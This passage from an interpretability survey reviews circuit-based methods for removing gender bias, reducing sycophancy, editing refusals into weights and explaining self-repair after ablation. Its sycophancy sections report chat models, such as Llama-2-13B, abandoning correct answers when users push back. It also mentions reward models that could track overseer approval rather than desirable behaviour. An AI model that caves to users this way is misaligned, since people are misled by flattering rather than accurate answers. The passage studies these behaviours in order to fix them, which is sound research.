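| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The table has no row for SHIFT with neurons because Marks and colleagues abandoned that version. They could interpret essentially none of the neurons, so the judge had no basis for choosing which to ablate. The neuron skyline avoids this problem by using labels, but it still performs badly, and on Gemma it makes the classifier worse. The neurons that contribute most to gender also help to identify the profession, as in the two-neuron example.

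Combining the first two measures shows how accurate the classifier is on biographies that fit the gender stereotype and on those that don't. Because the four groups are the same size, average accuracy on the stereotypical biographies (male professors and female nurses) equals profession accuracy plus gender accuracy minus 50. Average accuracy on female professors and male nurses equals profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50. The original Pythia classifier therefore gets 99.3% of the stereotypical biographies right and 24.5% of the others.

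By the same arithmetic, SHIFT without retraining raises Gemma's accuracy on the counter-stereotypical biographies from 35.8% to 74.5%, but lowers it on the stereotypical ones from 99.6% to 77.5%. Retraining brings these to 92.6% and 97.4%. So the activations still contained the information about professions, but the old final layer used it poorly.

Retraining did not bring the bias back, even though gender still predicts every label in the ambiguous set. Gender accuracy fell by 2 points on Pythia and rose by 0.9 points on Gemma. The original classifier relied heavily on gender when trained on the same data, so this is decent evidence that the ablation left little usable gender information.

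### Does human judgement match the labels?

On Pythia, without retraining, ablating the features that people chose gave the same profession accuracy as the feature skyline (88.5%) and a better worst-group accuracy (76.0% against 62.9%). The skyline had access to labels that separate gender from profession, which the human judges did not have. This is the main evidence for SHIFT's central claim that human judgment of the features can replace such labels when they are unavailable.

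The match is less impressive than it looks, though, because both methods picked 55 features from the same 67, and any two such selections must share at least 43. The random features in the table were drawn from all the autoencoder features, roughly half a million for Pythia, most of which would be inactive on any given biography. That control shows that finding influential features matters, but it provides little evidence about whether human judgement works better than ablating most of the circuit at random. Ablating a random 55 of the 67 features would be a more informative control.

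The human choice of features beat the "skyline" on the worst group, so the skyline isn't a true upper limit either. This may be because the skyline ranks features by their contribution to gender accuracy and ignores their other effects. On Gemma the skyline did better, by 80.8% to 76.0%. The two selections of 43 features can differ by at most three, so a few features can evidently make a large difference.

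### SHIFT as a benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT in order to compare autoencoders, and the resulting benchmark has become known as spurious correlation removal. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

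By this formula, the original SHIFT results without retraining score 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma.

A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replaces the human judge and rates how closely each feature relates to each concept, based on five passages and five words the feature promotes. It agreed moderately with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A faster variant skips the judge and ablates the features that contribute most to a separate gender classifier. This variant is fine for grading autoencoders, but it requires gender labels, which SHIFT was designed to do without.

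Karvonen and colleagues also found that a classifier may not rely on gender even when gender predicts the training labels as well as profession does. Their classifiers on Gemma-2-2B relied mainly on profession. With large training batches, gender accuracy was below 55%, so there was almost no bias to remove. They switched to small batches and, for Gemma, reversed the task, removing profession features to improve gender classification.

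Scores also vary widely with the autoencoder and the number of features cut. Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% profession accuracy on Pythia-70M with one autoencoder of a newer design, slightly better than the 88% they got from the 16 older ones in the original set-up. But Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, report scores of only 0.003 to 0.066 on the same model across four pairs of professions, after ablating just 20 features. Their weakest results came from combining eight autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They suspect that this produced more than 20 near-duplicate gender features, so some always remained, as happens when only one of several redundant routes is cut.

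### A faster way to choose the features

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces step 2 of SHIFT with a regression. The method, CircuitLasso, predicts the profession label from the autoencoder features at a single layer, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. A person then inspects the features with the largest coefficients and picks out the gendered ones. The regression takes little compute because it needs no gradients through the language model.

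These are the results with retraining. The times exclude the human judging.

| Model | Method | Features | Seconds | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | SHIFT | 49 | 356.3 | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Pythia-70M | CircuitLasso | 41 | 61.9 | 94.2 | 50.6 | 88.7 |
| Pythia-70M | Concept bottleneck | – | – | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SHIFT | 65 | 476.8 | 94.2 | 52.4 | 92.4 |
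| Gemma-2-2B | CircuitLasso | 55 | 72.5 | 95.1 | 52.8 | 92.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Concept bottleneck | – | – | 90.1 | 50.2 | 86.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SHIFT | 71 | 1,056.0 | 96.0 | 51.3 | 90.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CircuitLasso | 59 | 125.2 | 96.9 | 50.5 | 91.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Concept bottleneck | – | – | 94.7 | 50.0 | 91.5 |

(The feature counts for SHIFT differ from the 55 and 43 that Marks and colleagues cut, and the Gemma-2-2B accuracies differ slightly from theirs too.)

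CircuitLasso is about six to eight times faster and roughly as accurate, but it saves little time overall because most of the work is people judging features. If judging a feature takes one minute, 49 features take 49 minutes, and CircuitLasso saves about five minutes of computing.

Features from one layer do as well as a circuit that spans the model, though Yin and colleagues say that this experiment doesn't test multilayer circuit learning. One layer can be enough for a linear classifier because, at the layer the classifier reads from, a feature's direct effect on the output is its activation times a fixed number. Tracing the computation further back adds little if the aim is only to stop the classifier from using gender.

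SHIFT's lead over the concept bottleneck also shrinks as the models grow, from 9.8 points of profession accuracy on Pythia-70M to 1.3 on Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-2-9B, the bottleneck does better on the worst group. Writing down 20 relevant words for the bottleneck is also much less work than training autoencoders and reading dozens of features for SHIFT.

### Objections and replies

**Someone has to recognise the shortcut.** Marks and colleagues argue that the judge only has to decide whether a feature is relevant to the task, and doesn't need to know in advance what the shortcut is. This is an advantage over methods that need gender labels. But the judges in this experiment were the researchers who had built the shortcut into the data, and gender is easy to spot. Marks and colleagues also have harder cases in mind, such as a model whose training rewards fit "overseer approval" and "desirable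 behavior" equally well. A judge might struggle to tell from a few snippets which of the two a feature tracks, and Bias in Bios doesn't test this.

**Autoencoders miss part of the signal.** In the 2024 version, Marks and colleagues put the unexplained part at 1–15% of the variance in Pythia's activations. SHIFT keeps this error term in the computation because deleting it would break the model, but any gender information in the error also stays. Little seems to have remained here, since gender accuracies were 52% after retraining. Rare concepts are a bigger worry, because an autoencoder trained on general text may have no feature for them. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, fine-tuned autoencoders on text similar to the biographies and report a 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy when they used them in SHIFT. They used balanced labels to choose the features, so the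 gain may not carry over when a person chooses them.

**The task is too easy.** *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues this from experiments on Pythia-70M. Ablating only the 10 features found right after the embedding layer, where the model has done little more than look up each word, gave 85.6% profession accuracy, close to the 88.5% from ablating all 55. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier gave 93.7%, without an autoencoder.

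Deleting gendered words arguably only works if you already know that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT could reveal it. But the experiments show that tests on Bias in Bios can't establish whether SHIFT removes anything more abstract than a set of words. The post calls for harder tests, such as improving a classifier that detects deception or making a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) less sycophantic, and doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

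**A classifier is simpler than a language model that writes text.** The classifier has one output with two possible values and doesn't need information about gender, whereas a language model needs it at least to choose between "he" and "she". Cutting 55 gender features from a general-purpose model could therefore cause damage that wouldn't show up in profession accuracy, and Marks and colleagues didn't test for it.

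In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether ablating autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B could reduce demographic stereotypes while leaving the model able to recognise the demographics themselves. Ablating the features that contributed causally to race and gender stereotypes about professions reduced those stereotypes and preserved the model's accuracy at recognising names. For stereotypes about education, ablating features chosen by correlation worked better, so the best way to choose them may depend on the bias.

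## How does training only the circuit change a model's behaviour?

A language model needs information about gender, so removing its gender bias means changing how it uses that information. Training can do this, but ablation can't. Locate-then-update methods train only the weights inside a circuit and freeze the rest. In most experiments so far, this has damaged other abilities less than full fine-tuning. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right weights, because some edits with random heads or without a mask have worked nearly as well.

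### From edge scores to trainable weights

The procedure has four steps:

1. Score the model's components or edges with a discovery method.
2. Keep the highest-scoring ones and build a mask Π, which has a 1 for every weight that belongs to them and a 0 for every other weight.
3. Choose a loss that combines the change you want with the abilities you want to keep, such as L(θ) = L(θ, target examples) + β · L(θ, retain examples), where θ stands for all the weights.
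4. Train with the masked update θ ← θ − η · (Π ⊙ ∇L(θ)).

Here η is the learning rate and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so a weight with a 0 in the mask gets no gradient. It can still change, because some training algorithms, such as the widely used AdamW, also shrink every weight slightly at each step. The software then has to exempt these weights from the shrinking to keep them fixed.

Step 2 loses information, because edges don't have weights of their own. Suppose heads A and D both send signals to components B and C, and only the edge A→B scores above the threshold of 0.5:

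| Edge | Score | Training A's output weights | Training B's input weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A→B | 0.90 | changes it | changes it |
| A→C | 0.05 | changes it | no effect |
| D→B | 0.10 | no effect | changes it |
| D→C | 0.02 | no effect | no effect |

Even when the discovery method picks only the edge A→B, training can change other edges. A writes one vector to the residual stream, and both B and C read it, so training A's output weights also affects A→C. B reads the sum of what A and D wrote, so training B's input weights also affects D→B. If both sets of weights are trainable, three of the four edges can change.

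Training can recover some of this precision. Suppose A writes the vector (3, 2), B reads only the first number and C reads only the second. Ablating A would remove both signals, but training could change A's output to (0, 2), which removes the signal to B and keeps the signal to C. This requires retain examples that depend on C, since otherwise the loss would not penalise changes to the second number. If B and C read the same number, no change to A's output can stop the signal to B without also changing the signal to C.

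The mask also discards the size of the scores (0.51 and 0.90 both become 1) and sometimes their sign. A method that ranks components by absolute score will select those that suppress the behaviour along with those that promote it.

### Gender bias in GPT-2 Small

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, looked for the attention heads that make GPT-2 Small continue "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The doctor said that" with "he". They used 5,083 such sentences, built from 17 templates and 299 professions, and paired each with a counterfactual such as "The man said that". They then searched in three ways:

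- **Causal mediation analysis** patches one head at a time with its output on the counterfactual sentence. A head's score is the average proportional change in p(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / p(stereotypical pronoun). The method keeps the ten heads with the largest effects, which assumes that heads act independently.
- **ACDC**, with a threshold of 0.01 on the gap between the two pronoun probabilities, gave a circuit that contains MLPs and embeddings as well as heads.
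- **DiffMask+**, their own method, trains a mask over all 144 heads at once. Its loss rewards flipping the pronoun, penalises using more than about ten heads, and penalises changes to the model's overall predictions.

The three methods agreed on five of their top ten heads, which is strong agreement, since three random sets of ten would share 0.05 heads on average. Most of the heads were in the last four layers. However, Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation to GPT-2 in 2020 with different test sentences and found heads in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues conclude that the choice of dataset affects which heads a method finds.

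The training data was the balanced version of BUG, which has 25,844 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The loss was ordinary next-word prediction, with no separate retain term.

The table shows averages over five runs. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts Wikipedia text, so lower is better. BLiMP measures how accurately the model tells grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The last three columns give the share of cases where the model prefers the stereotypical option, so 0.50 means no overall preference.

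| Trained part | Perplexity | BLiMP | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original) | 23.69 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Whole model | 34.16 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Whole ACDC circuit | 32.89 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Last 4 attention layers | 26.67 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 10 random heads | 27.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
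| Causal mediation heads | 27.62 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| ACDC heads | 27.62 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| DiffMask+ heads | 27.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Full fine-tuning raised perplexity by 44%, while training only the DiffMask+ heads raised it by about 17%. Training ten random heads raised it by the same amount, so the smaller increase came from training fewer weights rather than from finding the right ones. Even 17% is a large increase for a small reduction in bias. One likely cause is that the BUG training data doesn't resemble Wikipedia. If so, a retain term on ordinary text might have helped.

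The evidence for localisation comes mostly from CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences that covers gender stereotypes in general. Only training the located heads reduced bias on this set, at best closing about a third of the gap to 0.50. On WinoBias, which tests stereotypes about occupations, training either the located heads or random heads produced no statistically significant improvement. Training the last four attention layers, a simpler method that needs only a rough idea of where the heads are, did produce a significant improvement on WinoBias. It also matched the best result on the professions sentences with less damage to perplexity.

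Chintam and colleagues used the professions sentences to choose the heads, yet after training, the model still preferred the stereotypical pronoun in those sentences at least 81% of the time.

Training the whole ACDC circuit did nearly as much damage as full fine-tuning because a circuit with few edges can still contain many weights. In GPT-2 Small, an attention head has about 0.2 million weights, an MLP has 4.7 million and the token embeddings have 38.6 million.

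The table's rows for the causal mediation heads and the ACDC heads are identical, even to the second decimal of perplexity. The two sets of heads seem to differ, since six of the DiffMask+ heads are in at least one set but only five are in both, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

### Sycophancy in chat models

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied one form of it in chat models that are now several generations old. After the model answered a question, the researchers replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and recorded whether it backed down. Llama-2-13B Chat apologised almost every time and abandoned 81% of its correct answers.

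To find the responsible heads, researchers replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt in which the user agrees with the answer. They measured how far this moved the model from "Apologies" towards "Yes, I'm sure". About 4% of the heads had a notable effect, and ablating the heads with the largest effects one after another cut the apology rate from 100% to 18%.

Pinpoint tuning edits the model by training the top 64 of its 1,600 attention heads and freezing everything else. Ablation was used only as a check. In the training conversations, the assistant keeps correct answers and apologises for wrong ones. Including both matters because a model trained only to keep its answers could score well by never admitting a mistake.

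In the table, "confidence" is how often the model declines to apologise, and "truthfulness" is how often it keeps a correct answer. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices instead of the original weights, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning.

| Training of Llama-2-13B | Confidence | Truthfulness | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
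| None | 0.1 | 18.9 | 33.9 |
| Whole model | 61.6 | 84.1 | 25.3 |
| 64 located heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 35.5 |
| 64 random heads | 60.1 | 74.1 | – |
| LoRA | 70.0 | 79.7 | 37.9 |
| LoRA on the located heads | 86.3 | 86.2 | 36.9 |

Pinpoint tuning, which trains only selected heads, reduced sycophancy more than full fine-tuning did and avoided the damage to arithmetic that full fine-tuning caused. The comparison is imperfect because the selected heads trained for 240 steps and the full model for 120. LoRA also preserved arithmetic without any localisation, so avoiding that damage doesn't require locating sycophancy in the model.

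Training the located heads improved truthfulness by 12.7 points more than training random ones, well outside the spread of the five random runs (a standard deviation of 4.7). Still, training random heads achieved about four fifths of the total gain. Most of the improvement evidently comes from the training data, and many different sets of heads can learn from it.

The edit's effect was also narrow. On a different test, which measures how often the model agrees with the user's stated opinions about politics, philosophy or language research, the share of sycophantic answers fell only from 83.5% to 81.3%. Full fine-tuning had about the same effect, lowering it to 80.7%. Chen and colleagues describe this as generalisation beyond the training set, but a drop of two points suggests that backing down when challenged and echoing opinions are largely separate behaviours.

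More recently, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) edited single neurons instead of heads. In *Perturbation Probing*, they set the output weights of 20 MLP neurons in Qwen3.5-2B to zero, without any training. Before the edit, the model gave up its correct answer on 11 of 30 questions when a user challenged it. Afterwards, it did so on none of them, though with so few questions the true rate could still be as high as 10%.

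The same neurons also help the model correct false claims in users' questions. Ablating ten of them lowered the correction rate on 200 such questions from 51.5% to zero, while doubling their activity raised it to 88%. When asked to confirm that London is the capital of France, the ablated model said yes and then explained that the capital is Paris. Liu and colleagues argue that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever conflicts with a false claim. This helps if the user made the claim at the start but hurts if the model has already given the right answer. Switching the neurons off could not separate the two behaviours, though training on both kinds of conversation might have.

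### Is a direction or a set of neurons a circuit?

A circuit specifies both components and the edges between them. Strictly speaking, then, 20 neurons are only a list of components, and so are the heads that Chintam, Chen and their colleagues trained. Once a method has turned its scores into a weight mask, the edit no longer uses the edges.

A direction is further from a circuit, because finding one doesn't show which components write along it or read from it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, searched for a direction that separates caving from standing firm. For each question, they averaged the activations from conversations in which the model switched to a wrong answer, then subtracted the average for conversations in which it kept the right one. The direction is the mean of these differences across questions.

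Before the main experiments, they set a test for directions. On questions not used to fit it, a direction had to distinguish caving from holding firm with an AUROC of at least 0.70. (AUROC is the chance that a random caving example scores higher than a random firm one, so 0.50 is guessing.) It also had to beat directions fitted to shuffled labels. They then removed the direction at every layer and measured how often the model gave up correct answers on new questions. As a negative control, they did the same with a direction that had failed the test.

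| Model | AUROC | Result of test | Change in answers given up (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | fail (negative control) | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | pass | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | narrow pass | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the edit reduced capitulation by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil take the negative control as evidence that the edit removes something specific rather than generally disturbing the model. The control is weaker evidence than they suggest, because its interval includes −4.8 percentage points, the effect they found in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama result is more informative because it rules out an effect of that size, which shows that a direction can predict a behaviour without the behaviour depending much on it. The same caution applies to locate-then-update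 methods, since a high score from a discovery method is also only a prediction about what an edit will do.

### Writing refusals into the weights

Circuit-restricted weight arithmetic combines a mask with task arithmetic. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, used it to make chat models refuse harmful requests in five categories without refusing harmless ones. This installs a behaviour, but it can equally be seen as removing the models' willingness to help with harmful requests. The method works as follows:

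1. Append an opening that refuses and an opening that complies to the same harmful request, and use EAP-IG to score how much each MLP neuron contributes to the difference.
2. Select the top 15–20% of neurons across all layers. Each corresponds to one column of an MLP's output matrix, so there is no doubt about which weights to train. They make up less than 5% of the model.
3. Train one copy of the model to refuse the harmful requests (θ⁺) and another to comply (θ⁻), updating only the selected columns.
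4. Add the scaled difference to the original weights: θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻).

Subtracting θ⁻ should cancel changes that both copies share, such as adapting to the format of the training data. For each model and category, Kasliwal and colleagues choose the α that gives the most refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones below 10% (or 15% for health and legal advice).

They compared the mask with training all the MLP output weights and with training the same number of neurons from the bottom of the ranking. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests refused.

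| Model and category | Original | All MLP output weights | Top-ranked neurons | Bottom-ranked neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, crime | 42.2 / 1.2 | 86.0 / 15.4 | 83.6 / 2.6 | 65.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, health | 12.2 / 1.2 | 49.2 / 13.8 | 51.4 / 10.8 | 19.0 / 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sexual | 8.4 / 1.2 | 63.6 / 3.8 | 63.8 / 7.2 | 46.2 / 1.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, crime | 34.8 / 0.4 | 83.0 / 3.0 | 90.8 / 2.8 | 79.8 / 2.8 |
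| Gemma-3-4B, health | 4.6 / 0.4 | 52.4 / 12.4 | 52.2 / 9.6 | 62.6 / 26.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, sexual | 8.0 / 0.4 | 75.0 / 3.4 | 74.2 / 3.2 | 70.6 / 3.2 |

Compared with training all the MLP output weights, the mask increased refusals of harmful requests by 1.5 percentage points and reduced refusals of harmless ones by 1.2 points, averaged over all five categories in these two models. With only one training run per setting, differences this small could be noise. Kasliwal and colleagues credit the circuit for the method's selectivity and highlight the first row, where the mask cut refusals of harmless requests from 15.4% to 2.6% with little downside, but that row is an outlier.

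The ranking clearly matters in Llama, where editing the top-ranked neurons worked better than editing the bottom-ranked ones by an average of 20 points on harmful requests. In Gemma the average advantage is under 4 points, although editing the bottom-ranked neurons made the model far too cautious about health. The bottom-ranked edits were at a disadvantage because they reused the α chosen for the top-ranked ones.

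The edits are selective between harmful and harmless requests, but not between categories of harmful request. In Llama-3.1-8B, the masks for two different categories share an average of 57% of their combined neurons, compared with 11% expected by chance. On a separate benchmark, the edit for crime raised refusals of health requests from 50% to 90%, more than the edit for health did. A developer who wanted to change the model's behaviour on only one topic would need a more precise method.

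### Strengthening a skill

The same method can also improve a model. *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, by Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), targets errors in mathematical reasoning. It compares a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model and finds the word where the incorrect one goes wrong, such as "no" in place of "the". It then learns a mask that selects the attention heads and MLP neurons that make the right word more likely when their output is doubled. It trains only those parts, for at most 50 steps, to make the right word more likely.

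Prakash and colleagues also ran the training without the mask, which makes it possible to see what localisation adds. These are the accuracies on the maths test:

| Model | Parts in the mask | Original | With mask | Without mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59% | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17% | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25% | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.44% | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

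The mask made almost no difference to accuracy. It wasn't needed to protect other abilities either, since no score on general knowledge or truthfulness fell by more than 0.6 points in any of these runs. The mask did help when a cruder method chose the words to train on. In that case, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on trivia questions fell by 4.0 points without the mask and 0.4 with it. Most of the method's benefit seems to come from training briefly on exactly the words where the reasoning fails.

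Freezing most of the model can matter much more when the training is less careful. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) adapted a sentiment classifier based on Llama-3.2-1B from Indonesian to four related languages, using at most 100 examples for each. Full fine-tuning reached 55.3% accuracy in the new languages, and training only the circuit's heads and the normalisation layers reached 54.4%. But on an unrelated task, sorting texts by topic, the fully fine-tuned model scored 12.2% and the circuit-trained one 69.3%. Training random heads from outside the circuit gave 64.3%. All the methods used the same learning rate, which they did not tune extensively for each method, so a lower rate might have reduced the damage from full fine-tuning.

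## Why can a behaviour survive the ablation of its circuit?

Removing the components that normally produce a behaviour doesn't always stop it. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads, the "name movers", copy the right name to the output in the indirect object task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablated all three, but the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits (the raw scores a model gives words before turning them into probabilities). Other heads compensated for the loss. A circuit that is enough to reproduce a behaviour can therefore leave out parts that an engineer would have to remove to stop it.

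### Measuring self-repair

A head can raise a word's score directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, or indirectly, by passing information to later components. Its direct effect is the change in the score when its contribution is removed and every other component keeps its original output. Its total effect is the change after an ordinary ablation, when later components recompute their outputs.

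You might expect the total effect to be larger, since an ablation can also break whatever depends on the head. In practice it is often smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the gap self-repair:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit. If no other component changed its output, ablating the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

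### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues reported the first case in their study of the indirect object circuit, where heads called "backup name movers" mostly take over copying the name once the name movers are ablated. Gong and colleagues later measured the combined direct effect of eight such heads at 0.57 logits before the ablation and 1.68 after it. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

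McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same thing in factual recall. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", resample-ablated one layer at a time, and measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed. In their examples, ablating an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads.

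Late MLP layers responded too. They normally lower the score of the model's top word, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation. Almost all the compensation there came from MLPs lowering the score less, rather than from new heads taking over.

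The study also ruled out dropout, which Wang and colleagues had earlier suspected as the cause, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favours networks with spare components.

To test whether single heads show self-repair on ordinary text, Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training data and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the correct word scored higher after the ablation than before.

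They found two mechanisms. One is LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model reads off its scores. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so LayerNorm scales up whatever remains. Suppose the correct word has a score of 12, of which the ablated head contributed 0.5, and the rescaling magnifies the rest by 2%. The new score is 11.5 × 1.02 = 11.73, a fall of 0.27 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and they treat the figure as a rough indication only. (Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which would be a smaller amount.)

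The other mechanism involves erasure neurons, which partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a word's score and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects and the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons usually accounted for much of the self-repair on any one token, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Also ablating a short, fixed list of neurons therefore wouldn't solve this kind of self-repair.

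### AND, OR and ADDER

Redundancy causes a different problem, because a discovery method may never find the spare parts. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three ways in which two components, A₁ and A₂, can feed a third one, B. In an AND relation, B needs both. In an OR relation, either is enough. In an ADDER relation, each makes its own separate contribution. Their toy transformer gives these outputs for B:

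| A₁ | A₂ | AND | OR | ADDER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| intact | intact | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| ablated | intact | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| intact | ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ablated | ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most discovery methods start from the intact model (the top row) and corrupt one input at a time. In the AND and ADDER columns, the output drops each time, so both inputs look important. In the OR column, as in the earlier case of two heads that can each produce "Rome", the output stays at 1, so neither input looks important.

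ACDC tests A₁ first and deletes it permanently because the output doesn't change. When it then tests A₂, the output collapses, so it keeps A₂. If it had started with A₂, it would have kept A₁ instead. Edge Pruning also keeps only one of the two, because one is enough and its objective penalises extra edges. EAP scores each edge with the other still intact, so it leaves both out. All three methods behaved this way on the toy transformer.

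The remedy is to search in the opposite direction as well, restoring one signal at a time in the corrupted run. This finds both inputs of an OR but can miss the inputs of an AND, because restoring only one of them does nothing. Chen and colleagues run both searches and label an edge AND if only the corrupting search finds it, OR if only the restoring search does, and ADDER if both do. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return circuits of similar size. Otherwise, some ADDER edges are mislabelled as AND or OR.

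The smallest set of inputs that reproduces a behaviour then differs from the smallest set that stops it when cut:

| Relation | Inputs needed to reproduce the behaviour | Inputs to cut to stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND | both | either one |
| OR | either one | both |
| ADDER | both | both |

Faithfulness tests only the middle column. The right-hand column corresponds to completeness, which Chen and colleagues measure by deleting the circuit from the model and checking how much task performance drops. Their rule covers each relation in isolation, with B connected directly to the output. In a real model, an engineer could also cut after B, where the two routes have merged, but that would remove everything else B sends on.

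Chen and colleagues compared ordinary and combined searches on three tasks in GPT-2 Small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Deleting a circuit found by the combined search reduced task performance noticeably more than deleting an ordinary circuit of the same size. The gap was largest for EAP, as the theory predicts. With ACDC and Edge Pruning, the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so a good faithfulness score does not guarantee that deleting the circuit will stop the behaviour.

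The combined search also gave more consistent results. For circuits of 5,000 edges on the indirect object task, the average number of differences between two Edge Pruning runs fell by about 510. Missing OR inputs may therefore partly explain why repeated searches return different circuits.

### How redundant are the name movers?

The two search directions can give very different results for the name movers in a real model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Restoring it in the corrupted run raised the right name's lead by 2.58 logits, more than any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowered the lead by only 0.29 logits, the twelfth-largest drop.

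The backup heads do not all respond to ablation in the same way. Head 10.2 behaved as a backup is expected to, with its effect growing from 0.05 to 0.31 logits after the name movers were ablated. Head 11.2 went from hurting the task by 0.36 logits to helping it by 0.24. But three others (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect before and after the ablation, so they are better described as doing part of the task all along. Head 9.0 could hardly have responded, because it is in the same layer as two of the name movers and in an earlier layer than the third.

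Ablating more heads doesn't always do more damage. Corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowered the right name's lead by 4.75 logits, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit gone, the remaining heads shifted the output towards the wrong name. A circuit ablation can thus leave a model biased against the old answer rather than neutral.

### Looking for backups after the main heads are gone

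Testing every combination of heads would find all the backups, but there are far too many combinations. Gong and colleagues offer a cheaper search for cases where the main heads are already known:

1. Ablate a candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the main heads, then ablate the candidate as well, and measure the additional change.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

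A backup scores highly because it matters much more in step 2. A head equally important in both conditions scores zero. The search needs two model runs per candidate, plus two shared by all candidates.

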